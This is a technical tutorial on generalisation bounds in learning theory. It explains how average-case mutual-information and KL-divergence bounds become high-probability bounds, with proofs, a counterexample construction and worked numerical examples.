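# From average-case to high-probability generalisation guarantees: turning KL-divergence terms into bounds that hold with probability 1 − δ

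## What an average guarantee says and what a high-probability guarantee says

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on how much worse a trained model performs on new data than on its training data. A model can fit its training data almost perfectly and still do badly on new data, because it has adapted to chance features of the training examples. Information-theoretic bounds, which became popular from about 2016, relate this gap in performance to how strongly the model depends on its training data. Many of them limit only the average gap over all the training sets that could have been drawn. Someone who has trained a model has one training set, and usually wants a limit that holds for that set except with some small, stated probability.

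### Samples, models and the gap

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2024) illustrates learning with medical records. Each record holds two biological markers and a label for the presence of a disease, and the algorithm turns a set of records into a rule that predicts the disease. A version with one marker is enough to define the terms. An example Z is one patient's marker level and correct diagnosis. The training sample S consists of n examples drawn independently from one unknown distribution. A model w is a threshold, and it classifies a patient as ill if the marker level exceeds w. The loss ℓ(w, Z) is 1 if the model misclassifies the patient and 0 otherwise.

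Averaging the loss over the sample gives the training loss. Averaging it over the whole unknown distribution gives the loss on new data, which nobody can compute directly. The generalisation gap is the difference:

gap(w, S) = (loss of w on new data) − (loss of w on S).

With this loss, both terms are error rates, so a gap of 0.07 means seven more mistakes per hundred new patients than per hundred training patients.

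Suppose a doctor fixes a threshold before seeing any data, and the loss lies between 0 and 1. By a standard result given in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021), the gap is then at most √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. For 10,000 patients and δ = 0.05, that is 0.012. The argument fails if the doctor uses the sample to help choose the threshold, because the choice then favours thresholds that happen to look good on those patients. Generalisation bounds account for this effect by adding a penalty for the choice.

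Many algorithms also make random choices. Given the sample S, such an algorithm draws its output W from a distribution over models called the posterior. The name comes from Bayesian statistics, but any procedure that turns a sample into a distribution over models defines a posterior, whether or not it uses Bayes' rule. A deterministic algorithm is the special case in which the posterior puts all its weight on one model. The prior Q is a reference distribution over the same models, and the analyst must choose it without looking at the sample used to evaluate the bound.

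### The KL term and its average

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a distribution P departs from a reference Q:

KL(P‖Q) = average, over w drawn from P, of ln(P(w)/Q(w)).

For continuous models, densities replace probabilities. The divergence is zero when P and Q are equal and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if P gives positive probability to a set of models that has probability zero under Q. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The KL term is the divergence from posterior to prior for the given sample.

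Suppose there are only four thresholds, A to D, and the prior gives each a probability of 0.25. For any sample, the algorithm puts probability 0.7 on the threshold with the fewest training errors and 0.1 on each of the others. The log-ratio of posterior to prior is ln(0.7/0.25) = 1.03 at the favoured threshold and ln(0.1/0.25) = −0.92 at the other three. The log-ratio at one drawn model is called the information density. Its average over the posterior is the KL term, which is 0.446 nats in this example.

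Now suppose the sample varies, and threshold A has the fewest errors on half of all possible samples and B on the other half. Averaged over samples, the algorithm outputs A and B with probability 0.4 each, and C and D with probability 0.1 each. Using this average distribution as the prior reduces the KL term to 0.253 nats on every sample. With this prior, the mean of the KL term over samples is the mutual information I(W;S), which is zero exactly when the model does not depend on the sample.

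The uniform prior cost 0.193 nats more, and that surplus is itself a KL divergence, from the average output to the uniform distribution. The pattern is general. Write P_W for the algorithm's average output distribution. Then for any prior Q,

average over S of KL(posterior‖Q) = I(W;S) + KL(P_W‖Q).

The log-ratio of the posterior to Q is the sum of the log-ratio of the posterior to P_W and the log-ratio of P_W to Q. The first term averages to I(W;S). The second depends only on W, whose overall distribution is P_W, so it averages to KL(P_W‖Q), which is positive unless Q = P_W. The average KL term is therefore larger than the mutual information for every prior other than P_W.

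*PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Randomized Empirical Risk Minimizers* (2007) already contained this observation and noted the difficulty with it. The best prior depends on the unknown data distribution, so a statistician cannot compute a bound that uses this prior from data alone. In practice, one picks some other Q and accepts the surplus this adds to the bound.

### The average bound

The remaining ingredient is a condition that keeps the loss from taking extreme values too often. A random variable X is σ-sub-Gaussian if, for every real number λ,

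E[exp(λ(X − E[X]))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/2),

where E denotes expectation. The right-hand side is what a Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ would give. Any variable confined to an interval of length b − a satisfies the condition with σ = (b − a)/2, so a loss between 0 and 1 has σ = 1/2. Averaging n independent copies shrinks σ by a factor of √n, just as it shrinks a standard deviation.

If the loss of each fixed model is σ-sub-Gaussian on a new example, then

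|E[gap(W, S)]| ≤ √(2σ² I(W;S)/n),

with the expectation running over both the sample and the draw of the model. The proof compares the real situation with one in which W and S are independent, at a price of I(W;S).

The result began in a study of data analysis, *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015), which considered an analyst who computes m statistics from one data set and reports whichever looks most interesting. Russo and Zou showed that this selection introduces an average error, or bias, of at most σ√(2I), where I is the mutual information between the choice and the computed values. If the analyst chooses in advance, I is zero and so is the bias. If the analyst reports the largest of m independent Gaussian noise values, I equals ln m and the bound is σ√(2 ln m), which the true bias approaches as m grows. So, as a bound on the average error, the inequality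 is not loose in general.

Xu and Raginsky (2017), in *Information-theoretic analysis of generalization capability of learning algorithms*, applied the argument to learning, with models in place of statistics, and removed the restriction to a finite list. They also replaced the information about the training losses with the information about the sample itself. This quantity can be larger but is often much easier to evaluate.

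Take n = 10,000 training examples, a loss between 0 and 1, and a KL term of 100 nats. For scale, 100 nats is the cost of singling out one model from about 2.7 × 10⁴³ that the prior treats as equally likely. The average bound needs the mutual information, which the KL term on one sample does not supply, so suppose that the KL term is 100 nats on every sample. By the identity above, I(W;S) is then at most 100, and

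|E[gap]| ≤ √(2 × ¼ × 100/10,000) = √0.005 ≈ 0.071.

Averaged over samples and draws, the error rate on new patients exceeds the training error by at most 7.1 percentage points. More data lowers this bound only if the mutual information grows more slowly than n. If the mutual information is infinite, the bound guarantees nothing. Hellström, Durisi and colleagues (2023) note in *Generalization Bounds* that this can happen when a deterministic algorithm computes a continuous model from continuous data.

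Current work still starts from this inequality. *The geometry of invariant learning* (2026) uses it to study data augmentation. *Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent with Predictable Virtual Noise* (2026) identifies controlling I(W;S) as the main difficulty, particularly for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. This is the usual way to train neural networks, and its only randomness may be the starting point and the order and grouping of the examples.

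### What the average can hide

Suppose an algorithm's gap is 0.7 on one training sample in ten and 0 on the other nine. Its average gap is 0.07, which is within the limit of 0.071, but a hospital that trains once has a 10% chance of getting a model whose error on new patients is 70 percentage points higher than its training error. A second algorithm, with a gap of 0.07 on every sample, has the same average. However, a limit that holds with probability at least 0.95 must be at least 0.7 for the first algorithm, while 0.07 is enough for the second.

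An average does restrict rare events to some extent, through Markov's inequality. For a random variable X that is never negative, and any a > 0,

P(X ≥ a) ≤ E[X]/a.

If the mean is 0.07, the chance of a value of 0.7 or more is at most 0.1. The erratic algorithm reaches this bound exactly, so no smaller bound follows from the mean alone.

The gap can also be negative, so Markov's inequality, which requires a nonnegative variable, does not apply to it. The average bound limits |E[gap]|, where positive and negative gaps can cancel. For example, an algorithm with a gap of +0.5 on half of all samples and −0.5 on the other half has an average gap of zero. Bounding the average size of the gap, E|gap|, requires a separate result.

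### Three statements one may want

When an algorithm learns, both the sample and the model drawn from the posterior are random. A guarantee can average over both, over the model only, or over neither.

| Statement | Averaged over | Random, with failure probability δ | Dependence measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average bound | sample and model | nothing | mutual information |
| PAC-Bayes bound | model | sample | KL term for the sample at hand |
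| Single-draw bound | nothing | sample and model | information density at the drawn model |

The right-hand column gives the quantity in the classical version of each bound, following Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". In a PAC-Bayes bound, the gap averaged over the posterior is at most some ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample. In a single-draw bound, the probability covers both the sample and the draw of a model from the posterior, and the limit applies to the gap of that one model.

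Whether a user needs a PAC-Bayes bound or a single-draw bound depends on how the model is deployed. Hellström and Durisi (2020), in *Generalization Bounds via Information Density and Conditional Information Density*, match the PAC-Bayes bound to an algorithm that draws a new model at every use, and the single-draw bound to one that draws once. For a hospital that draws a new random threshold for each patient, the relevant gap is the posterior average. A hospital that draws one threshold and keeps it all year is exposed to that threshold's own gap, which can be much larger. As with the erratic algorithm, if the posterior puts weight 0.1 on a model with gap 0.7 and the rest on models with gap 0, the average is only 0.07, but the hospital has a 10% chance of spending the year with a gap of 0.7. Deep learning usually resembles the second hospital, as Hellström and colleagues point out, because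 the user keeps the single network that one training run produced. For a deterministic algorithm the two cases are the same, since there is no draw to average over.

All three statements concern the loss averaged over new patients, and none measures how reliable the prediction is for a particular patient. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (Simeone and Romano, 2025) makes this point about information-theoretic bounds and turns to other methods for individual inputs.

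Names vary between authors. *PAC-Bayes, MAC-Bayes and Conditional Mutual Information* (2021) calls average bounds "MAC-Bayes", for "mean approximately correct", and single-draw bounds are also called "pointwise" or "de-randomised" PAC-Bayes. *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds* (2022) describes bounding the expected gap as an easier task than bounding the probability of a large gap.

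### Why "high-probability" means log(1/δ)

Hellström and Durisi call a bound "high-probability" only if it depends at most logarithmically on 1/δ, so a bound that holds with probability 0.95 does not automatically qualify. Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues use the same definition, but note that some authors apply the term to any bound whose failure probability can go to zero as the sample grows.

The example of the threshold fixed in advance shows what the narrower usage captures. As above, one limit on its gap is √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)). Applying Markov's inequality to the squared gap, whose mean is at most 1/(4n), gives another limit, √(1/(4nδ)). At n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the limits are 0.012 and 0.022, both small enough to be useful. Suppose instead that a hospital group fixes 1,000 thresholds in advance, for 1,000 different tests with 10,000 patients each, and wants all the limits to hold at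 once with probability 0.95. By the union bound, it is enough for each limit to fail with probability at most 0.05/1,000 = 0.00005. The logarithmic limit then rises to 0.022, while the other rises to 0.71, which is almost no guarantee for a loss that cannot exceed 1.

Converting one kind of bound into another can easily lose the logarithmic dependence on 1/δ. Hellström and Durisi give the example of a well-known PAC-Bayes bound that depends on δ through log(1/δ) when it contains the KL term for the observed sample. An earlier relaxation replaces that term with the mutual information, and the dependence becomes 1/δ.

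## See what the average bound gives by itself

Suppose an analyst knows the mutual information I(W;S) but not how the KL term varies from one sample to the next. Before applying Markov's inequality, the analyst must bound the average size of the gap, E|gap|. Xu and Raginsky do this by treating the sign of the gap as part of the algorithm's output. The sign has two possible values, so it adds at most ln 2 nats of information, and the average bound becomes

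E|gap| ≤ √(2σ²(I(W;S) + ln 2)/n).

In the running example, with 10,000 examples and 100 nats, this is 0.071, the same as before to three decimal places. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the gap exceeds a in size is at most 0.071/a, which equals 0.05 when a is 1.42. A loss between 0 and 1 cannot have a gap larger than 1, so this argument gives no guarantee at 95% confidence beyond what was already known.

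### An inequality for a single event

A better approach bounds the probability of a large gap directly. Take two distributions P and Q over the same outcomes, and an event E that is rare under Q. If P is close to Q in KL divergence, E cannot be very common under P. Bassily, Moran and colleagues (2017), in *Learners that Use Little Information*, made this precise. With the divergence in bits,

P(E) ≤ (KL(P‖Q) + 1) / log₂(1/Q(E)).

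For the proof, write p for P(E) and q for Q(E), and discard everything about the outcome except whether E occurred. This reduces P and Q to two coin flips, with probabilities p and q of heads. Merging outcomes in this way never increases the KL divergence, because of the convexity of the logarithm's negative, so

KL(P‖Q) ≥ p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

The right-hand side is the binary KL, the divergence between two coin flips. Expanding the logarithms gives

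p log₂(1/q) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − q)) − h(p),

where h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the entropy of a coin with bias p. The middle term is never negative, and h(p) is at most one bit. Therefore KL(P‖Q) ≥ p log₂(1/q) − 1, and rearranging this gives the lemma.

For example, suppose E has probability 1/1,024 under Q and 1/2 under P, and let P and Q be identical once conditioned on whether E occurs. The divergence is then 4.0 bits, and the lemma bounds the probability of E under P by (4 + 1)/10 = 1/2, which is its actual probability under P. Bassily and colleagues use a similar example to show that the inequality is tight.

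*Tighter Information-Theoretic Generalization Bounds* (Liu, Fan and Gündüz, 2026) derives the same inequality as a special case of a family with a free parameter. It also shows that reducing the problem to two coin flips loses nothing when only the divergence and the probability of E under Q are known. Any large improvement therefore requires information beyond those two quantities.

### The tail bound

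To apply the lemma to learning, let P be the actual joint distribution of the sample and the model. Let Q be the joint distribution in which the model is drawn independently of the sample, from the algorithm's average output distribution. Then KL(P‖Q) is the mutual information between the sample and the model, here d bits. Let E be the event that the gap exceeds ε in absolute value.

Under Q the model has nothing to do with the sample, so it behaves like a threshold fixed in advance. Hoeffding's inequality gives Q(E) ≤ 2 exp(−2nε²) for a loss between 0 and 1. It follows that log₂(1/Q(E)) is at least 2nε² log₂ e − 1, which is larger than 2nε² − 1. Whenever 2nε² exceeds 1, the lemma yields

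P(|gap| > ε) ≤ (d + 1)/(2nε² − 1).

This is a single-draw bound.

In the running example, 100 nats is 144.3 bits. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives 2nε² = 145.3/0.05 + 1 ≈ 2,906, so ε ≈ 0.38. The bound on the average gap was 0.071, so requiring 95% confidence makes the bound more than five times as large.

Part of this increase comes from rounding log₂ e = 1.44 down to 1. Hellström and Durisi (2020), in *Generalization Error Bounds via mth Central Moments of the Information Density*, give a sharper version, with all quantities in nats:

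|gap| ≤ √((2σ²/n) · ((I(W;S) + h(δ))/δ + ln 2)) with probability at least 1 − δ.

This lowers the limit to 0.32. The mutual information is still divided by δ, so the limit grows like 1/√δ as δ shrinks.

Bassily and colleagues sketch a proof for deterministic algorithms that shows where this division comes from. For such an algorithm, I(W;S) is the entropy of the output, which is the average of log₂(1/probability of the output). By Markov's inequality, this logarithm exceeds d/δ with probability at most δ. Otherwise, the output is one of at most 2^(d/δ) models, and a union bound over those models controls the gap. With 144 bits and δ = 0.05, that set can contain 2^2,885 models, although a typical output might need far fewer bits to identify.

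Another of their proofs applies Markov's inequality to the KL term and substitutes the result, d/δ, into a PAC-Bayes bound. Bounds that keep the KL term for the observed sample, such as one in *Information Complexity and Generalization Bounds* (Banerjee and Montúfar, 2021), do not need this step.

### Many runs and a monitor

Xu and Raginsky obtained a similar result by a different method, which also covers unbounded sub-Gaussian losses. They show that the gap is at most ε in size with probability at least 1 − δ if

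n ≥ (8σ²/ε²) · (I(W;S)/δ + ln(2/δ)).

Their proof adapts the "monitor technique" from *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2015), a study of analysts who choose each question after seeing the answers to earlier ones. The technique repeats the procedure until a rare failure is likely to occur at least once, then uses a bound on the average to rule this out.

Suppose the guarantee is false, so that the gap exceeds ε with probability greater than δ. Imagine running the algorithm on m = ⌊1/δ⌋ independent samples of size n. For δ = 0.05 there are 20 runs, and the chance that at least one has a gap above ε is more than 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64. In general, this chance is more than one half. A monitor then reports the model with the largest gap, along with its run number and the sign of the gap. The monitor must know the true data distribution, so this is only a thought experiment. The average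 size of the reported gap is more than ε/2.

The average bound limits the same quantity. Because the runs are independent, their information adds up to at most m · I(W;S). The monitor's choice of a run and a sign has 2m possibilities, which adds at most ln(2m). Together these give

ε/2 < √((2σ²/n) · (m · I(W;S) + ln(2m))).

If n satisfies the condition above, this inequality is false, so the guarantee must hold. In the running example, the 20 runs use 2,000 nats, and the choice of run and sign adds 3.7. The square root is 0.32, and doubling it gives a limit of 0.63.

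The table compares the four limits when the mutual information is 100 nats.

| Method | Limit at δ = 0.05 | Limit at δ = 10⁻⁶ | Limit falls below 1 only if δ exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov's inequality on the size of the gap | 1.42 | 71,000 | 0.071 |
| Xu and Raginsky | 0.63 | 141 | 0.020 |
| Bassily and colleagues | 0.38 | 85 | 0.0073 |
| Hellström and Durisi | 0.32 | 71 | 0.0050 |

At δ = 10⁻⁶ every method gives a vacuous bound, although a threshold fixed in advance would have a limit of only 0.026. The bound of Bassily and colleagues would need about 500 million examples instead of 10,000 to get back to the limit of 0.38 at this confidence, even if the mutual information did not grow with the sample.

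Xu and Raginsky point out that the required sample size is logarithmic in 1/δ when the mutual information is small enough. The condition I(W;S) ≤ δ ln(2/δ) is sufficient. At δ = 0.05 the limit is 0.18 nats, about a quarter of a bit, and at δ = 10⁻⁶ it is 0.000015 nats. An algorithm that learns anything substantial from its data will usually exceed these limits.

The monitor technique does not always produce a factor of 1/δ. It was originally used with differential privacy, a condition under which replacing one training example changes the probability of any set of outputs by at most a fixed factor, plus a small additive allowance. Replacing one example affects only one of the monitor's runs, so the combined procedure satisfies the condition with the same factor however many runs there are, which gives a high-probability bound. Mutual information instead grows in proportion to the number of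 runs. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* reports the same contrast for stability conditions based on KL divergence or total variation, which lead to tails that decay only polynomially. *A necessary and sufficient stability notion for adaptive generalization* (2019) informally conjectures that no condition whose main parameter worsens under independent repetition can give high-probability generalisation, and reports no known exception to this pattern.

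### An algorithm that pays the full cost

No better proof can remove the factor of 1/δ, because Bassily and colleagues construct an algorithm that reveals only a few bits about its sample and yet fails with probability at least 1/n.

Suppose there are N equally likely inputs, where N is far larger than the sample size n, and the correct label of every input is 1. Choose about 4 · 2ⁿ/n subsets, each containing half of the inputs. For each subset T, define a model that labels inputs in T as 1 and the rest as 0, so that it is wrong on half of all inputs. One more model labels every input 1 and is never wrong.

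Given a sample, the algorithm checks whether all n inputs lie inside one of the subsets. If so, it outputs the model for the first such subset. Otherwise it outputs the model that always answers 1. The training error is zero either way, but the gap is 1/2 for a subset's model and 0 for the model that always answers 1.

A random sample lies entirely inside a given subset with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Summing this over all the subsets bounds the probability of a bad model by 4/n. The sum overcounts samples that lie inside several subsets. If the subsets are random, a sample lies inside a given pair of them with probability about 4⁻ⁿ, so the overcount is at most about 8/n², which is no more than half of 4/n when n ≥ 4. Therefore, when N is large enough, some choice of subsets gives a bad model with probability p between 1/n and 4/n.

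We take the algorithm's average output distribution as the prior. The algorithm is deterministic, so the KL term is log₂(1/prior probability of the output). On a good sample, the output has prior probability 1 − p, and the KL term is nearly zero. On a bad sample, the output has prior probability at most 2⁻ⁿ, because the algorithm outputs that model only when the sample lies inside the model's subset. The KL term is therefore at least n bits, and its average over the bad samples is at most n + 2 bits.

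For n = 10,000 the numbers are as follows.

| | Good samples | Bad samples |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | at least 0.9996 | 0.0001 to 0.0004 |
| KL term | less than 0.001 bits | about 10,000 bits |
| Gap | 0 | 0.5 |

The mutual information, which is the average of the KL term, is at most about 4 bits, or 2.8 nats. No sample has a KL term near this value. On a bad sample the KL term is about 6,930 nats, large enough to reveal the failure clearly, but averaging multiplies it by a probability of at most 0.0004. The average bound is 0.012, which is correct for the average gap but does not show that a gap of 0.5 is possible. Putting the KL term of a bad sample into the same formula in place of the mutual information gives 0.59, which is above the true gap.

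A bound of the form √((I(W;S) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)) would be false for this algorithm. At δ = 0.00009 it would limit the gap to 0.025, but the gap is 0.5 with probability at least 0.0001. A larger constant in front would not make the bound true. As n grows, the mutual information stays below 5 bits, so the limit at a δ just under 1/n shrinks to zero, while the gap on bad samples stays at 0.5. By contrast, the tail bound of Bassily and colleagues overstates the probability of failure by a factor of at most about four in this example with n = 10,000.

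The failures here have probability close to 1/n, far below the 5% of the running example, but the construction can be adapted to that level. Let each subset contain 82% of the inputs, so that each bad model is wrong on the other 18%. A sample of 10,000 lies inside a given subset with probability 0.82^10,000, or about e^(−1,984). With enough subsets for slightly more than 5% of samples to lie inside one, the mutual information is about 0.05 × 1,984 ≈ 99 nats, which is within the allowed 100. This algorithm has a gap of 0.18 with probability above 0.05. At this confidence, no valid bound that uses only the mutual information can therefore be lower than 0.18, and the best limit in the comparison above is 0.32.

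Nobody would train a model this way, and many practical algorithms with the same mutual information I(W;S) may never fail so badly. Distinguishing the two kinds of algorithm requires the KL term for the actual sample, or at least more about the KL term's distribution than its mean, such as its higher moments.

### Confidence boosting

Another way to recover a logarithmic dependence on 1/δ is to change the algorithm. Confidence boosting, which goes back to Schapire in 1990, trains separate models on disjoint parts of the data and uses held-out examples to choose among them.

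Suppose a single run succeeds with probability at least 1/2. If k runs use independent data, they all fail with probability at most 2⁻ᵏ. Taking k = ⌈log₂(2/δ)⌉ makes this probability at most δ/2, which takes 6 runs for δ = 0.05 and 21 runs for δ = 10⁻⁶.

The remaining task is to find a successful run. With v held-out examples, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound show that all k validation errors are within

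η = √(ln(4k/δ)/(2v))

of the corresponding errors on new data, except with probability δ/2. If some candidate has an error of at most ε on new data, the candidate with the lowest validation error has an error of at most ε + 2η. Bassily and colleagues state the result without the extra 2η, and the validation-set sizes in their theorem and its proof differ by a factor of four, so anyone who needs exact constants should derive them again.

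Choosing the model with the lowest validation error controls the error on new data. To control the gap, *Boosting the Confidence of Generalization for L2-Stable Randomized Learning Algorithms* (2022) proposes choosing the model whose training and validation errors are closest. In the running example, we can split the 10,000 examples into six chunks of 1,500 and a validation set of 1,000. If a run on 1,500 examples still has a mutual information of at most 100 nats, the bound of Hellström and Durisi limits each run's gap to 0.26 with probability at least 1/2. The validation errors are accurate to within η = 0.056, so the selected model has a gap of at most 0.26 + 2 × 0.056 ≈ 0.37 with probability at least 0.95.

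This is slightly worse than the 0.32 obtained without boosting. Boosting helps when δ is small. Suppose δ = 10⁻⁶, with 21 chunks of 400 examples and a validation set of 1,600. If the mutual information is again at most 100 nats per run, the same calculation gives a limit of about 0.65, compared with 71 without boosting.

Boosting achieves this while increasing the information that the output can reveal. Bassily and colleagues bound the boosted algorithm's mutual information by kd + log₂ k bits, which is 868 bits for six runs of 144 bits each. Confidence improves because the runs are independent and the validation data is fresh.

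The validation set is also useful without any information-theoretic bound. In the six-run example, it estimates the selected model's error on new data to within 0.056, regardless of the mutual information. The average bound adds a guarantee, available before training, that at least one candidate is likely to have a small gap.

Theorists still use this method. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) uses repetition and validation to turn bounds on expected error into high-probability bounds. This takes ⌈log₄(2/δ)⌉ runs, or only three for δ = 0.05, and each run must succeed with probability at least 3/4. For a loss that is either 0 or 1, *Generalized Adaptive Boosting and the Geometry of Mistakes* (2026) notes that one can start from any constant failure probability below 1.

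The main drawback of boosting is that each run uses less data. *Learning with Differential Privacy* (2015) gives a boosted guarantee in which each run has the error rate of an algorithm trained on n/(ln(3/δ) + 1) examples, about a fifth of the data at δ = 0.05. A model trained on so few examples may be considerably less accurate than one trained on the full sample, even if its generalisation gap is small. Boosting also requires more training runs, although each is smaller. The guarantee applies to the selected model, which has seen only one chunk of the training data, not to the model the original algorithm would produce from all 10,000 examples.

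## Derive the log(1/δ) bound from an exponential moment

The subset construction above showed that a bound stated in terms of mutual information alone must include a factor of 1/δ. A bound that keeps the KL term for the observed sample can avoid this factor. The standard derivation uses an exponential moment, the expectation of e raised to λ times the gap.

The result is essentially due to the statistician Olivier Catoni, according to Alquier, who proves it for bounded losses. Fix a prior Q, a number λ > 0 and a confidence parameter δ before seeing the sample, and suppose that the loss of every fixed model is σ-sub-Gaussian. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the sample S, every posterior P satisfies

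E_P[gap] ≤ (KL(P‖Q) + ln(1/δ))/λ + λσ²/(2n),

where E_P[gap] is the gap averaged over models drawn from P. A larger λ reduces the first term and increases the second.

### Changing from posterior to prior

The posterior depends on the sample, so Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to a model drawn from it. It does apply to a model drawn from the prior. The Donsker–Varadhan inequality connects the two. For any function h of the model for which E_Q[e^h] is finite,

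E_P[h] ≤ KL(P‖Q) + ln E_Q[e^h].

To prove it, multiply the prior by e^h and rescale the result so that the probabilities sum to one. This gives the Gibbs distribution

G(w) = Q(w) e^{h(w)} / E_Q[e^h].

The log-ratio of P to G is then ln(P/Q) − h + ln E_Q[e^h]. Averaging over P gives

KL(P‖G) = KL(P‖Q) − E_P[h] + ln E_Q[e^h].

A KL divergence is never negative, and the inequality follows. The two sides are equal when P = G.

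We can check the inequality on the four thresholds from the first section. The prior is uniform, the posterior puts probability 0.7 on A and 0.1 on each of the others, and the KL term is 0.446 nats. Let h be ln 7 at A and zero elsewhere. The posterior average of h is 0.7 × ln 7 = 1.362. The prior average of e^h is (7 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 2.5, whose logarithm is 0.916, and adding the KL term gives 1.362 again. The two sides are equal because this posterior is the Gibbs distribution for h. If h is ln 7 at B instead, the right-hand side is still 1.362, but the posterior average falls to 0.195.

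Kullback already knew the formula for finite sets, and Donsker and Varadhan proved the general case. Hellström and colleagues list "shift of measure lemma" and "compression lemma" among the formula's other names. The previous section's single-event inequality is a special case. If h equals ln(1/Q(E)) on the event E and zero elsewhere, then E_Q[e^h] is less than 2, and rearranging the formula gives P(E) ≤ (KL(P‖Q) + ln 2)/ln(1/Q(E)), which is the lemma of Bassily and colleagues in nats.

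That lemma compared two joint distributions of sample and model, so the KL term in its bound was averaged over samples. The derivation below changes measure separately for each sample, which replaces that average with the KL term of the individual sample.

### The five steps

1. Bound the exponential moment for one fixed model w. Its gap is the average of n independent terms with mean zero, so the expectation of e^{λ gap} is a product of n factors. By the sub-Gaussian condition, each factor is at most exp(λ²σ²/(2n²)). Multiplying them gives E_S[exp(λ gap(w, S))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/(2n)).

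2. Average over the prior. The bound in step 1 is the same for every model, so it also holds on average over models drawn from Q. Fubini's theorem then allows the two expectations to change places: E_S E_Q[exp(λ gap)] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/(2n)). This step requires a prior that does not vary with the sample.

3. Change measure. For each sample, the Donsker–Varadhan inequality with h = λ gap gives exp(λ E_P[gap] − KL(P‖Q)) ≤ E_Q[exp(λ gap)]. The right-hand side does not contain P, so the inequality holds for all posteriors simultaneously. Write M(S) for the largest value (strictly, the supremum) of λ E_P[gap] − KL(P‖Q) over all P. Then E_S[exp(M(S))] ≤ exp(λ²σ²/(2n)).

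4. Apply Markov's inequality. The variable exp(M(S) − λ²σ²/(2n)) is positive and its mean is at most 1, so it exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ.

5. Take logarithms. Except with probability δ, M(S) − λ²σ²/(2n) ≤ ln(1/δ). Every posterior therefore satisfies λ E_P[gap] − KL(P‖Q) ≤ λ²σ²/(2n) + ln(1/δ), and dividing by λ gives the result.

The bound is one-sided. Repeating the argument for the negative of the gap, with a failure probability of δ/2 for each direction, bounds the gap in both directions and replaces ln(1/δ) with ln(2/δ).

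It is easy to break step 2 by accidentally using a prior that depends on the sample. Suppose an analyst trains a model and then uses the resulting posterior as the prior. The KL term is zero, and with a suitable λ the formula limits the gap to 0.012 at n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, as it would for a model fixed in advance. This limit is false for a model that has overfitted, because step 1 needs models drawn from the prior to be independent of the sample. The prior may still depend on the unknown data distribution. For example, it can be the algorithm's average output distribution, which is the same whichever sample appears.

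*PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference* (2016) starts its proof with a change of measure, as do Hellström and colleagues. Both proofs then need Markov's inequality only for E_Q[exp(λ gap)], which depends on the prior and the sample but not on the posterior.

### Why the cost is ln(1/δ), and why it is added

If a KL term has a mean of 100 nats and δ = 0.05, Markov's inequality bounds it by 2,000 nats with probability at least 0.95, because it multiplies the whole mean by 1/δ.

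Now apply the same inequality to e^Y for some variable Y. With probability at least 1 − δ, e^Y ≤ E[e^Y]/δ, and taking logarithms gives

Y ≤ ln E[e^Y] + ln(1/δ).

Markov's inequality still introduces a factor of 1/δ, but taking the logarithm turns it into an added term, log(1/δ). In step 4, the exponent is λ times the gap, minus the KL term, minus a constant. Because the KL term is already in the exponent when we apply Markov's inequality, the KL term and log(1/δ) are added in the final bound, here as 100 + 3.0 nats.

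Applying Markov's inequality to the pth power of a variable gives a bound between the two cases. As Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues explain, this bound scales as (1/δ)^(1/p). At δ = 10⁻⁶, that factor is 1,000 for p = 2 and about 4 for p = 10, although the moments usually grow with p.

A bound that grows only as log(1/δ) requires a bound on E[e^Y], which is a much stronger assumption than a finite mean. The sub-Gaussian condition bounds this moment for the gap of a fixed model, but nothing bounds it for the KL term. In the subset construction with n = 10,000, the KL term is at least 6,931 nats with probability at least 0.0001, so ln E[e^KL] is at least 6,922. Applying Markov's inequality to e^KL would therefore give a limit of more than 6,900 nats for an algorithm whose KL term averages less than 3. The five-step proof avoids this problem by leaving the observed KL value in the final formula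 and bounding only an exponential moment under the prior.

A finite list of models also shows why the KL term and ln(1/δ) add. If there are M models, the prior is uniform and the posterior puts all its weight on one model, the KL term is ln M. A union bound over the list gives each model a failure probability of δ/M, and Hoeffding's inequality turns this into ln(M/δ) = ln M + ln(1/δ). Alquier shows that the PAC-Bayes bound recovers exactly this result with the best λ, and describes PAC-Bayes bounds as a generalisation of the union bound to infinite sets of models. In the running example, 100 nats corresponds to the list of 2.7 × 10⁴³ models mentioned earlier. Requiring 95% confidence has the same effect on the bound as making that list 20 times longer.

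### The running example

Suppose the analyst expects a KL term of 100 nats and chooses λ accordingly before seeing the sample. The two terms of the bound are equal, and their sum is smallest, when

λ = √(2n(KL + ln(1/δ)))/σ.

For 10,000 examples, σ = 1/2 and δ = 0.05, this is 2,870. If the KL term then turns out to be 100 nats, the limit is

(100 + 3.0)/2,870 + 2,870 × ¼/20,000 = 0.036 + 0.036 = 0.072.

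The table repeats the calculation for smaller values of δ, with a new λ chosen for each one. The last column shows Hellström and Durisi's limit from the previous section for a mutual information of 100 nats.

| δ | ln(1/δ) | Limit from the sample's KL term | Limit from the mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.0 | 0.072 | 0.32 |
| 10⁻³ | 6.9 | 0.073 | 2.2 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 13.8 | 0.075 | 71 |
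| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 0.080 | 71,000 |

The first limit is a PAC-Bayes bound and the second is a single-draw bound. The first also assumes that the KL term is 100 nats on the observed sample, whereas the second assumes only that it is 100 nats on average.

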